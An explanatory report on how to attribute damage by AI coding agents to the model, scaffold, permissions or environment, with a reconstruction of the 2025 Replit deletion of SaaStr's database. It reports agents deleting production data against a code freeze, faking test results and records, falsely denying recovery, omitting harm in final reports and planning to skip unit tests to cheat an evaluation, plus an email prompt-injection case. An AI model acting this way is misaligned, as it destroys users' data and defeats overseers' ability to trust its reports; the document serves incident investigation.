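# Attributing AI Coding Agent Failures to the Model, the Scaffold or the Permissions

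## What can fail when a coding agent does damage

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and runs actions on a computer, such as shell commands, file edits and database statements. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, write features and manage servers. They often let an agent take dozens of steps without checking each one, and some of those steps are destructive. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents of all kinds, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Coding agents account for 67 of them, the largest share. In 72 of the 199, somebody suffered real harm, most often lost data. In 62 of those 72, there was no attacker, and the agent was doing what its task asked for. Public catalogues favour incidents that people like to write about, so these counts are a poor measure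 of how often agents fail.

When no attacker caused the damage, someone has to work out which part of the system failed. Wang and colleagues note that a deleted database can result from a careless model, too much authority or a misunderstood task, and each needs a different repair. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, a list of 487 publicly disclosed events, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) write, "Agent failures are system failures", meaning that a model's behaviour has consequences only in combination with the credentials, tools and authority that people have given the agent.

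Both groups use the same example. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, an online programming service, deleted the production database behind the live site of SaaStr, a community for software founders. It did so during a code freeze, after the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission.

### One request, followed through the system

The *model* in a coding agent is the trained language model, which reads a body of text called the context and chooses the next action. The *scaffold*, which many engineers call the harness, is the software around the model. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven subsystems in each, including one that determines which actions run immediately, which need approval and which the agent may never take. The scaffolds they studied range from about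 100 lines of code to around a million.

Developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses the example of a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The scaffold first combines the user's request, a system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far, and sends them to the model. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. Here the tool is the shell and the command is `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests but has not yet run on the user's computer.

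The scaffold then compares the tool call with its permission rules. It may run the command, pause for the user's approval, or block it. If the command is blocked, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another way. If the rules allow the command, the scaffold passes it to the shell, which starts the test program, and the output (three failures, in Anthropic's example) goes back into the context. In the next turn, the model calls a tool to read two files. It then edits one of them and runs the tests again. When all three pass, it writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop.

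The test program also runs under somebody's identity. Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. If the tests need a database, the test program typically reads an address and a password from a settings file and logs in. A command that changes cloud servers does much the same with a stored token. The database or cloud service receives a valid credential, so it cannot tell the agent's actions from those of the credential's owner. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for authenticating AI agents, lists this gap as one of four classes of failure in documented incidents.

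Wang and colleagues built a code repository in which running the tests destroys data. In this reconstruction of the Replit incident, the user asks the agent to repair a broken search function. According to a text file in the repository, the preview, test and production versions of the application share one database, and the test setup recreates a table in that database every time it runs. An agent that runs `make test` to check its repair therefore wipes 1,206 production records. A careful programmer would also run the tests, and Anthropic's guide gives `npm test` as an example of a trusted command that users may want to approve in advance. An approval prompt would not help much, because the command looks the same whether the tests use a temporary database or the live one.

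### The four places where a fault can lie

| Place | Typical fault | Who usually controls it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It chooses a destructive command although the context shows the danger | Model developer | Further training, or a different model |
| Scaffold | It drops a standing rule when it shortens a long conversation | Tool vendor | Resend the rule with every request, or enforce it in code |
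| Permissions | A login for development work can also delete production tables | User, or the user's organisation | Least privilege: only the access that the task needs |
| Environment | The test suite uses the live database | Infrastructure provider, or the team that set up the project | A separate test database, and backups beyond the reach of the agent's credentials |

A fault in the model is a bad choice given what its context contained. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by two models. In 64 of them, the agent had already read a tool output that showed the hazard, and in none of them did the agent's text mention the hazard before the harmful step. Those 64 look like faults of the model. In the other 100, no tool output had shown the hazard beforehand, so the case against the model is weaker, though one can still say it should have looked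 harder.

The scaffold largely determines what the model reads. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on the agent OpenClaw whose user had told it to suggest email deletions but not carry them out. The assistant compacted its context in this way, lost the instruction and deleted more than 200 emails, which from the outside looks like the model ignoring an instruction.

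In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that users who report worse results after a scaffold update typically blame the model. The team then ran 35 successive releases of the scaffold Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as much text and nearly twice as many tool calls. Although the experiment measured the quality of bug fixes, not deletions, it shows that an agent's behaviour can change while its model stays the same, and some of these updates install automatically.

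Permissions are what the agent is technically able to do, whoever granted it. They can be hard to separate from the scaffold, which often enforces them. If the code that should show an approval prompt has a bug, the fault lies in the scaffold, but if the user has switched the prompts off, it lies in the permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, separates two settings. The sandbox limits what commands can touch, by default allowing access to the current project folder but not the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. A user can remove both with a single option, which OpenAI labels as dangerous. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) calls the combined result of all such settings *effective authority*, meaning what the agent can cause given its tools, its credentials, the systems within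 reach and the controls that somebody actually enforces.

The environment is how the systems are arranged, especially whether development, test and production are separate and whether usable backups exist. It is easily confused with permissions because both affect what the agent can reach. In the rebuilt Replit repository, the tests need a database login to work, but that login leads to the live database. The fix is to give the tests their own database rather than remove the login. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* treats environment and permissions together because code that an agent writes can use any file, credential or network connection available where it runs. OpenAI advises users to separate workloads that must not share data and to keep credentials outside the place where the agent runs.

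The third column of the table is only a rough guide to who controls what. Anthropic and OpenAI both develop models and sell scaffolds, and a company that hosts an agent may also issue its credentials and run its databases. The division is still useful because it helps each party see what it can repair. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) give the same reason for their own categories of causes in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

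### What counts as a cause

An investigator can ask, for each of the four places, whether the harm would still have happened without that factor. Lawyers call this the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and tort law. Several factors can pass it at once. In an ordinary case of concurrent causes, each factor is necessary for the harm and none is sufficient alone, and courts commonly hold every wrongdoer involved liable for all of the harm.

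Damage by coding agents often has several contributing causes. In the rebuilt repository, the records survive if the model asks before it runs the tests, if the scaffold blocks commands that touch the database, if the login cannot delete tables, or if the tests have their own database. One event can therefore have contributing causes in the model, the scaffold, the permissions and the environment. The Replit deletion has a possible cause in each: the model chose the commands during a freeze, the scaffold did not block them, the credentials gave access to production, and development work shared a database with the live site.

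The but-for test fails when either of two factors would have done the damage alone. Suppose an agent deletes the production tables while holding two credentials, each of which allows the deletion. Revoking only one would not have prevented it, so neither credential passes the test, although revoking both would have. The investigator therefore has to consider removing both at once. Courts also depart from the test in such cases and generally impose liability.

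Engineers investigating a failure can treat a missing safeguard as a cause of the harm, because their purpose is to find out what to change. They can count as a *contributing cause* any factor whose removal would have prevented the harm or made it less likely. The lack of an approval step is a contributing cause if adding one would have had that effect. Courts, by contrast, are usually reluctant to hold people liable for harm they failed to prevent, unless they had a duty to prevent it.

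"Less likely" has to be in the definition because models are random. A language model usually draws its output from a range of possible continuations, so the same request in the same repository can lead to `make test` in one run and to a question for the user in the next. In the rebuilt Replit incident, current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions. In an otherwise identical copy whose tests used a temporary database, all 15 sessions kept their records. Wang and colleagues accordingly define the effect of a hazard *H*, here the shared database, on a harm *h* for a given model *M* as a difference between two probabilities:

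τ_M = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

The word "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard rather than observing where it occurs. If τ_M is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely for that model. The harm may still not occur on every run, so a rerun without harm proves little. With a harm rate of one half, three runs in a row will all end without harm one time in eight, even with the shared database still in place.

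Probabilities also limit what anyone can conclude about the original event. Suppose an approval rule would have cut the harm rate from 50% to 10%. Its absence was a contributing cause by any reasonable standard, but nobody can know whether the rule would have stopped this particular deletion.

Many people would rather hear of a single "root cause", but the term is used in different ways. Wang and colleagues use it for the cause closest to the agent's decision. If an agent deletes the wrong database, they record "wrong target", even if the user's request was unclear. Others use it for much earlier causes. Ezell and colleagues place the agent's errors of observation and decision nearest to the incident and trace them to earlier design choices and circumstances. NASA (2000) told investigators to determine "dominant and contributing root causes", in the plural, in its rules for investigating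 mishaps. Safety specialists disagree about whether a root cause exists at all. Calling something a contributing cause claims less, and an investigator can test one factor at a time.

Even when the model contributed to a failure, replacing it may not be the best repair. Wang and colleagues ran five current models on 108 rebuilds of 96 incidents. Differences in environment and task between the rebuilds explain 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between the models explain 2%. The models can still be at fault, but they tend to make the same choice in the same surroundings, so swapping one for another seldom helps. All five models caused harm in 18 of the rebuilds, and none did in 51. In the remaining 39, the outcome depended on the model, so a swap could help.

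### The action and the size of the loss

The factors that led to a deletion may have little to do with how much the victim lost. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a practitioner's report of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. Nobody could recover the backups because the same credentials reached both the live database and the backup store. Here the but-for test must be applied separately to the deletion and to the permanence of the loss. The agent could still have deleted the live database if the backups had used separate credentials, so sharing credentials did not cause the deletion, but it did make the loss permanent.

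Some scaffolds limit the damage from only some actions. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can go back to that copy by pressing a key twice. Anthropic warns that these copies don't protect databases or other remote systems. A model error that the user could undo in seconds in an edited file can therefore destroy a company's records in a remote database.

Sometimes a destructive action causes no loss. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who had switched off their coding agents' approval prompts and whose machines held credentials for production databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, the statement that deletes a table, against production systems. Both tables were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so no production data was lost and the organisation recorded no incident.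 However, its controls would not have distinguished a scratch table from a customer table.

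## Secure the record, and do not rely on the agent's explanation

When a team finds that an agent has deleted a database, it wants the data back first, but much of the repair work removes evidence. Restoring a backup can overwrite the damaged database, revoking the agent's credential makes it harder to establish later what the credential allowed, and closing the terminal may discard unsaved context. The team should still do these things, but copying a few items beforehand gives it a much better chance of telling a fault in the model from a fault in the permissions.

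Server logs alone rarely show why an agent failed. A database log can show that a valid login dropped a table at 14:02, but not which instructions were in the model's context or whether the user had seen an approval prompt. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *event reconstruction*, which establishes what happened, from *state reconstruction*, which establishes what the AI system consisted of at the time. This state includes the active instructions, the retrieved context, the model and its configuration, the available tools and identities, the controls that fired and the approvals that people gave. The paper is about insurance claims, where a firm has to prove how its own AI system caused a loss, but an engineer looking for the fault needs much the same record. Conventional computer forensics deals mainly with break-ins and malware,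 whereas an agent can cause a loss with authorised prompts and valid credentials.

### What to copy first

The most useful single item is the *trace*, the ordered record of a run's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. Other evidence sometimes disappears sooner. The table shows roughly the order in which evidence disappears in one common setup, a coding agent on a developer's computer with a database in the cloud. The order will differ somewhat in other setups.

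| What to copy | Who usually holds it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Context of the open session, temporary files, environment variables | User's computer, or the vendor's cloud sandbox | Closing the session, or the scaffold's next summary of the conversation |
| Damaged database and the state of its backups | Database host, or the user's own team | Restoring the data, or the automatic expiry of old backups |
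| Credential scopes | The service that issued the credential | Revoking or reissuing the credential |
| Permission settings and scaffold version | User's computer, or the organisation's administrator | Tightening the settings after the incident, or an automatic update |
| Stored trace | User's computer, scaffold vendor, model developer | Retention limits |
| Database and cloud audit logs | Database or cloud provider | Retention limits; some logs exist only if the customer had switched them on |
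| Exact model version, system prompt, change logs | Model developer and scaffold vendor | Replacement or retirement of the version |

Anyone investigating a failure should save the open session first, before asking the agent what it did. Each new turn, including a question, adds text to the context and may trigger another summary.

The investigator needs to know which backups existed at the time of the deletion, when each was made and which credentials could delete them. A useful record of a credential covers who issued it, to whom and which operations it allowed, rather than the secret itself. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record how the agent got its access, since the user or the developer may have supplied the credential, or the agent may have created its own account. They also want developers to record the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it.

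After a failure, a worried user will often switch the approval prompts back on within the hour and lose the original permission settings. Copying the settings file first takes a few seconds. The scaffold's version number is also worth recording, since an update can change the agent's behaviour.

Retention limits matter most for records held by other companies. In May 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. An accidental deletion probably violates no usage policy, so an investigator would have had to plan on 30 days. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could also agree with either company that it would store nothing by default, in which case any full trace would have to come from the customer's side. These terms differ between accounts and may have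 changed since, so one of the first jobs is to look up the account's terms.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work, such as handling financial decisions or using somebody's account to make purchases. They admit that storage costs and privacy are reasons to keep logs for less time. A user who wants a vendor to keep its logs should ask early and in writing, and give the session identifier and the time of the incident. OpenAI's form for reporting problems already let users include a conversation ID, which the company could use to find the logs.

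The investigator then has to match the records to each other. Leung and colleagues count evidence as good enough for an insurance claim only when the records are both retained and correlated. Session identifiers help where they exist, but the trace and the database log come from different computers and often have only the time in common. A clock that is two minutes slow can put a `DROP TABLE` before the tool call that caused it, so the investigator should note the time zone and clock error of each source.

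### Which record bears on which cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan published a framework in August 2025 that connects suspected causes with the information needed to test them. It sorts causes into three groups and draws on methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation.

*System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next. The four kinds are training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. A fault in any of them can affect every user at once. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could not confidently identify a single cause, but it suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial together caused the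 problem. The framework therefore requires change logs for both the model and the scaffold.

*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use of the agent and fall into three groups: the task definition, the tools and the information. The user's request may be vague or conflict with another instruction. The agent may have more tool access than the task needs, or may be unable to see the full output of a command it ran. A document may be wrong, inaccessible or planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote login access to a user's computer and made changes that left it unusable.

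*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the agent does during the run, and the framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Any of them could occur in the rebuilt Replit repository, where the tests use the live database. If the agent never opens the file that describes the shared database, the error is in observation. If it reads the file but does not connect it with the test command, the error is in understanding. If its reasoning makes the connection and it runs the tests anyway, the error is in decision-making. If it sets up a temporary database but gets the address wrong, the error is in execution. It is easy to see from the trace whether the agent opened the file. Telling an error of understanding from a bad decision is much harder, because the difference may appear only in the reasoning text, or not at all. The terms describe observable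 behaviour and do not imply that an agent has a human-like mind.

These groups do not match the four places where a fault can lie. Training and scaffold are both system factors. Permissions and environment are both contextual factors, mostly under tools, although different people may control them. An investigator who stops at "contextual factor" still has to find out whether the login had too much access or the test database was missing. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and advise placing each factor in the category that best suggests a repair.

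Their table marks which of the three groups each kind of information can help to identify. Condensed, it looks like this:

| Kind of information | Items | Factors they help to identify |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompts; logs of scaffold components | System |
| Activity logs | User prompts; external information, such as web pages | Contextual |
| Activity logs | Reasoning text; responses and actions; timestamps, identifiers and location | All three |
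| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs; system artifacts | System |
| System documentation and access | Configuration, such as random seeds, version and temperature (how much the output varies); access to the model and system | All three, mainly by rebuilding the incident |
| Information on tools | Identity and version; actions and services enabled; usage guides; access requirements; stored user data; state; errors and limits | Contextual |

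Only five of the 18 items relate to cognitive errors, and one of those, access to the same model and system, may require the developer's cooperation. Information on tools is often easier to get, because users know which accounts they gave the agent access to and what they had installed. An outside investigator can therefore often learn much about the permissions but little about the model. This may bias the finding towards the user's mistakes simply because the evidence for them is easier to get.

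The table is too strict in places. It treats user prompts as irrelevant to cognitive errors, but nobody can judge whether an agent misread a request without seeing the request. It also has no separate entry for backups, although an investigator needs information about them to explain why a data loss was permanent.

Ezell and colleagues use the EchoLeak vulnerability to show what public information can and cannot establish about a failure. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, disclose confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public accounts establish that the malicious email reached the model and that the scaffold stopped neither the email nor the disclosure. They don't establish why the filters failed, since Microsoft has not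 published their design. They also don't establish whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's request, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text to determine which happened, and would also need the change logs for Copilot's defences to judge whether the repair is adequate.

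### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

After an agent deletes data, users often ask it why. The answer can be a fluent admission of guilt, such as the "confession" of the agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026. The scaffold handles the question like any other request and has not stored the reasons for the earlier tool call. The model composes its explanation from the text in its context, including the commands, their output, any standing rules and the question itself, so someone who had only read the transcript could write much the same thing.

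The wording of a question can also bias the agent's explanation. "Why did you ignore the code freeze?" assumes that the agent knew about the freeze. Ezell and colleagues note that users may reward agreeable answers over correct ones, and that training on such feedback encourages models to flatter. Suppose the scaffold dropped the freeze instruction when it summarised the conversation, before the deletion. The user's question puts the instruction back into the context, and the model may then write that it saw the rule and broke it. That explanation would wrongly attribute the scaffold's fault to the model, and only the saved context from before the deletion would reveal the mistake.

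Agents also omit or deny harm when nobody has accused them of anything. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents and used code to check the files and databases after each session. The agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash (57%) and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna (37%). These counts combine denials with omissions, and an agent that had read nothing about a shared database knew of no damage to report, so the counts do not measure lying. But they do show that a final message reporting success is nearly worthless as evidence that no harm occurred. The Replit agent also made false statements about what it had done.

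An investigator can still use a confession as a list of leads. If it names a file, a command or a token, the logs will usually show whether the agent used it. But the stated motive should carry no weight unless something recorded before the deletion supports it. Wang and colleagues go further and exclude agents' accounts of their own actions from the evidence on causes.

Reasoning text from before the harmful step is better evidence than a later explanation, because it was normally in the context when the model chose the command and so could have influenced the choice. If the text contains a false assumption, such as "this is the staging database, so I can reset it", the investigator can look for its source, which might be a misleading file name. Sometimes the text contains the whole plan. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study at OpenAI by Baker and colleagues, in which an agent's reasoning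 showed a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping its unit tests.

Silence in the reasoning is much harder to interpret. Ezell and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, note that written reasoning is not always faithful to the process that produces the action. Baker and colleagues also found that strong penalties for reasoning about cheating can teach a model to hide the behaviour. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether it penalised the content of the reasoning in training, because a clean-looking trace is weaker evidence if it did.

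Even unfaithful reasoning can show what information reached the model. In 15 of the 164 harmful sessions whose transcripts Wang and colleagues analysed, the agent quoted the evidence of the hazard but did not treat it as a risk. Such a quotation proves that the model had received the evidence, but it does not explain why the model continued.

### Why press reports need checking

People outside the companies involved often have only news stories to work from. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to collect 253 records of incidents and check each against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's own post-mortem, a security advisory or the victim's account. The check confirmed 168 records unchanged and another 76 after a correction. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. The 30% that needed correction is not an error rate for journalism, because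 the AI agents that compiled the records may have introduced some of the errors.

Most corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model. These errors matter a lot for attribution, because an investigator who has the wrong model name or date reruns the incident on the wrong model or the wrong release of the scaffold.

Omissions in reports are a bigger problem than errors. According to Wang and colleagues, reports seldom give the model's version, the system prompt, the scaffold, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Twelve of their 108 rebuilds never reproduced the harm, mostly because the reports left out what had led the agent to the harmful step. Ezell and colleagues found that two public databases that draw on news articles, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, also lack activity logs, system details and information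 about tools.

A company's own statement is usually more detailed than a news story, but the company has an interest in where the blame falls. Wang and colleagues list press reports that attributed an outage to an Amazon coding tool's decision to delete and recreate an environment, along with Amazon's reply, which blamed misconfigured access controls. Both accounts may be right, since the tool's decision and the access controls could each have contributed to the outage.

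One of the two records that conflicted with their sources concerned *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season about five weeks before its premiere. According to the summary of this claim in Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), published by the news site Omni, the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited material, and the agent had deleted the whole project beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Omni's headline nevertheless stated as fact that an agent had deleted the season. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed on the same day.

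The next day's coverage was no clearer. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that an AI agent deleted the season, although the line under its headline has TV4 blaming human error and a failed backup. By 19 October, TV4 had investigated and found that human error caused the deletion and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told *Aftonbladet* that the problem was a failed backup and that the raw footage had survived. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* also reports the denial.

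Örn, Euronews and Prada all took the accusation from *Aftonbladet*, and Lindqvist gave her denial to the same newspaper, so their reports add little to each other. TV4's finding deserves more weight than the unnamed sources, because TV4 made an inquiry and put a named executive behind the denial. But TV4 is an interested party, and Priestley's report of the finding includes no logs. The server's log might not settle the matter either, because it would show which account deleted the files but not whether an editor or an agent on the editor's computer was using it. To find out, an investigator would need that computer's records, including any agent trace, and a list of the people and programs that could use the account. The failed backup is less disputed, and it explains why TV4 had to have the season edited again and postpone the premiere to 2027.

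## Reconstruct the Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, began building a web app with Replit's coding agent on 10 July 2025 and posted about it on X almost every day. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin does not code, so he gave the agent written requests. The main first-hand sources are his posts, SaaStr's later articles and a statement by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Lemkin supported much of his account with screenshots of the agent's messages. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

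Masad confirmed the deletion on 20 July, writing that "Replit agent in development deleted data from the production database," in a post reproduced in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025). He gave no command, no reason and no number of records. The figures in the press come from the agent, which told Lemkin that it had wiped the records of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* later repeated both numbers. SaaStr had the data back by then and could have checked them, but it does not say that it did.

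The earlier dates in the timeline below come from *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), which goes through Lemkin's posts day by day. The last column shows whether Replit confirmed each event, Lemkin reported it, or only the agent's messages support it.

| July 2025 | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Lemkin starts the project | Lemkin |
| 13 | The agent adds invented people to the database, and overwrites the database without asking | Lemkin |
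| 16 | The agent passes off hard-coded data as test results | Agent's messages |
| 17 | Lemkin complains of fake data, fake reports and false claims about a unit test; he also says the agent keeps ignoring code freezes | Lemkin |
| Night of 17–18 | The agent deletes data from the production database | Replit for the deletion, Lemkin for the time and the freeze |
| Night of 17–18 | The agent runs `npm run db:push` | Agent's messages |
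| 18 | The agent puts the loss at 1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies | Agent's messages, later SaaStr |
| 18 | The agent says that a rollback is impossible | Lemkin |
| 18 | The rollback works | Lemkin; Replit confirms that it had backups |
| 20 | The agent breaks another code freeze | Lemkin |
| 20 | Masad acknowledges the deletion and announces changes | Replit |

Sources differ by a day on when Lemkin posted about the successful rollback. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) dates the post to 19 July, whereas LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces it with the date 18 July. Time zones may explain the difference. The date of the deletion is less certain. In his "Day 9" post of 18 July, which Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces, Lemkin wrote that he and the agent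 had rewritten core pages by the end of the previous day, "And then — it deleted our production database." Rebholz reports that he was working past midnight, so the deletion could have happened on 17 or 18 July.

The same post also helps date the final freeze. If Lemkin and the agent were rewriting pages on 17 July, the freeze cannot have covered the whole day and probably began that evening. An instruction that recent is less likely to have dropped out of the model's context.

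### Which command emptied the database

In the screenshots that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* describes, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. `npm run` starts the project script with the name that follows, so the exact effect depends on a project file that Lemkin has not published. A script named `db:push` usually alters the database's tables to match those described in the app's code. It changes nothing if the two already match, but it can destroy data if the code has dropped or renamed a table that the database still holds. Replit's current manual, *Development and production*, warns of this danger when users publish an app, because the data is lost unless they confirm that a change is a renaming. The rewriting on 17 July could have caused such a mismatch, but that is a guess.

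If the database was already empty when the agent looked, as its stated reason implies, the push cannot have emptied it. In its first message on the subject, as quoted by Hackaday, the agent said that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that something had since "cleared the data".

There are at least two ways to read this. The records may still have been there when a faulty query returned nothing, and the push then destroyed them, which is roughly SaaStr's account. Alternatively, an earlier action may have emptied the database, and the agent named the wrong command as the cause. That action may have been a test run, since The Register reported that Lemkin found soon afterwards that Replit could not guarantee to run a unit test without deleting a database. Masad's statement fits both versions. In the experimental rebuild by Wang and colleagues, the test suite wipes the records,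 so the rebuild reproduces the shared database but not the command that the agent named.

The agent's confession does little to decide between them. Tom's Hardware quotes the question that prompted part of it, in which Lemkin asked whether the agent had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent's answer repeated the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, all of which were already in the question. The agent also exaggerated, writing that it had destroyed "months of work" when the project was nine days old.

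Even Lemkin's own account changed over time. In a later SaaStr article, *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, he gives the "exact message" he received in words that differ from the screenshots, and he describes the nine days as a month. An investigator should quote the posts from that week and treat the later articles as commentary.

### When the agent invented the records

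Most of the dated evidence suggests that the agent did not create the fake records to hide the deletion, though many reports treat them as part of a cover-up. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), for example, says the agent deleted the database and then fabricated reports and user data to hide what it had done. But Lemkin was already complaining about invented people on 13 July, and he wrote the post about "fake data, fake reports" on 17 July, day 8 by the count in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. In that post, he said the fake data covered up bugs and did not mention a deletion.

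The best-known fabrication, a database of 4,000 fictional people, has no firm date. The Register lists it among "other errors" that Lemkin described in a video. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* leaves the order unclear. It says that Replit deleted the database and "fabricated replacement data to cover up bugs". "Replacement" suggests that the fake data came after the deletion, but "bugs" suggests that it came during the earlier trouble. The creation times of the fake records, if they survive, would show which came first. Until someone produces them, the fabrication should be a separate finding, because a habit of filling gaps with invented data would need a different fix from an attempt to hide a deletion.

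It is unclear what Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters were about. According to SaaStr's account, they concerned the code freeze. But The Register quotes Lemkin as saying that he told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this" directly after describing the fictional people, so "this" could mean making up data. Only the prompts would show how many of the eleven forbade changes to the database.

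### The false claim about recovery

The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all database versions. Both statements were wrong. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already said that a rollback reverses "any database changes" along with the code. In a changelog entry on 16 May, Replit had also announced new ways to look through earlier versions of an app, including one called "time travel" (Replit, 2025). Hackaday nevertheless reported that Replit had no rollback feature, as the agent had told Lemkin.

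Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin did it manually. Fast Company, as quoted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit. Both could be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback button. SaaStr says he had spent 100 hours on the app before the deletion. Heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of work, which looks like a misreading of that figure.

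Lemkin later told Fortune that he should not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and that he would have found out that "it was wrong". Taken literally, this would mean that the database was never deleted, which Masad's statement makes very unlikely. Lemkin probably meant the claim that the data was gone for good.

### Model, scaffold, environment and permissions

The evidence against the *model* is that it violated instructions. The standing instructions in a file called replit.md included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and required the agent to show every proposed change first. The database push broke that rule under any interpretation. It was also a poor response to a database that appeared empty, because altering the tables could neither restore the records nor explain where they had gone. The agent quoted the rule only after the deletion,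 so the model may not have had it in context beforehand, but Lemkin had repeated his instructions so often that it would be surprising if no copy remained in context.

The model's false claim about recovery is a separate fault, attributable to both the model and the scaffold. According to TechTarget, Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which puts part of the blame on the scaffold. Even without the documents, the model could have said that it didn't know. The false claim didn't cause the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it and never tried the rollback.

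In the *scaffold*, the freeze existed only as text that the model read. SaaStr's account calls a true code freeze "simply impossible within Replit's architecture" at the time, and Masad acknowledged the "pain" in his reply without disputing this. Users also had no planning-only mode, so the agent could act on any question they asked it. Nothing in Lemkin's published screenshots suggests that the agent needed approval before it ran the push. An enforced freeze, a planning-only mode or an approval step might have stopped the deletion, so their absence is a plausible contributing cause. How plausible depends on what Lemkin was asking the agent to do that night, which his published posts don't establish.

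The fault in the *environment* has the best support, because both sides agree on it. Heise online reports that Replit used one database for preview, testing and production. Replit wrote the same about its apps when it announced separate databases, according to the opening lines reproduced by PulseAugur. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit engineer's post, adds that sharing one database had made changes simpler. A separate development database would have kept pushes and test runs in the development environment from reaching the live records, so an investigator can call the shared database a contributing cause without knowing which command did the damage.

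The Stack, however, doubts that "production" is the right word for a quickly built pet project, heise online calls it a demo app, and SaaStr says the app never shipped. The records were apparently real. If the app had no live users, the harm was the loss of data during development, and separating development from production might not have protected that data.

Replit created the database, issued the login and gave it to the agent. The usual description of incidents therefore fits this one worst on *permissions*, because saying that the user "granted" the agent access to production would present a platform default as a decision. Lemkin does not seem to have granted anything so specific. SaaStr's account says, "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database", and includes the question "Our fault?"

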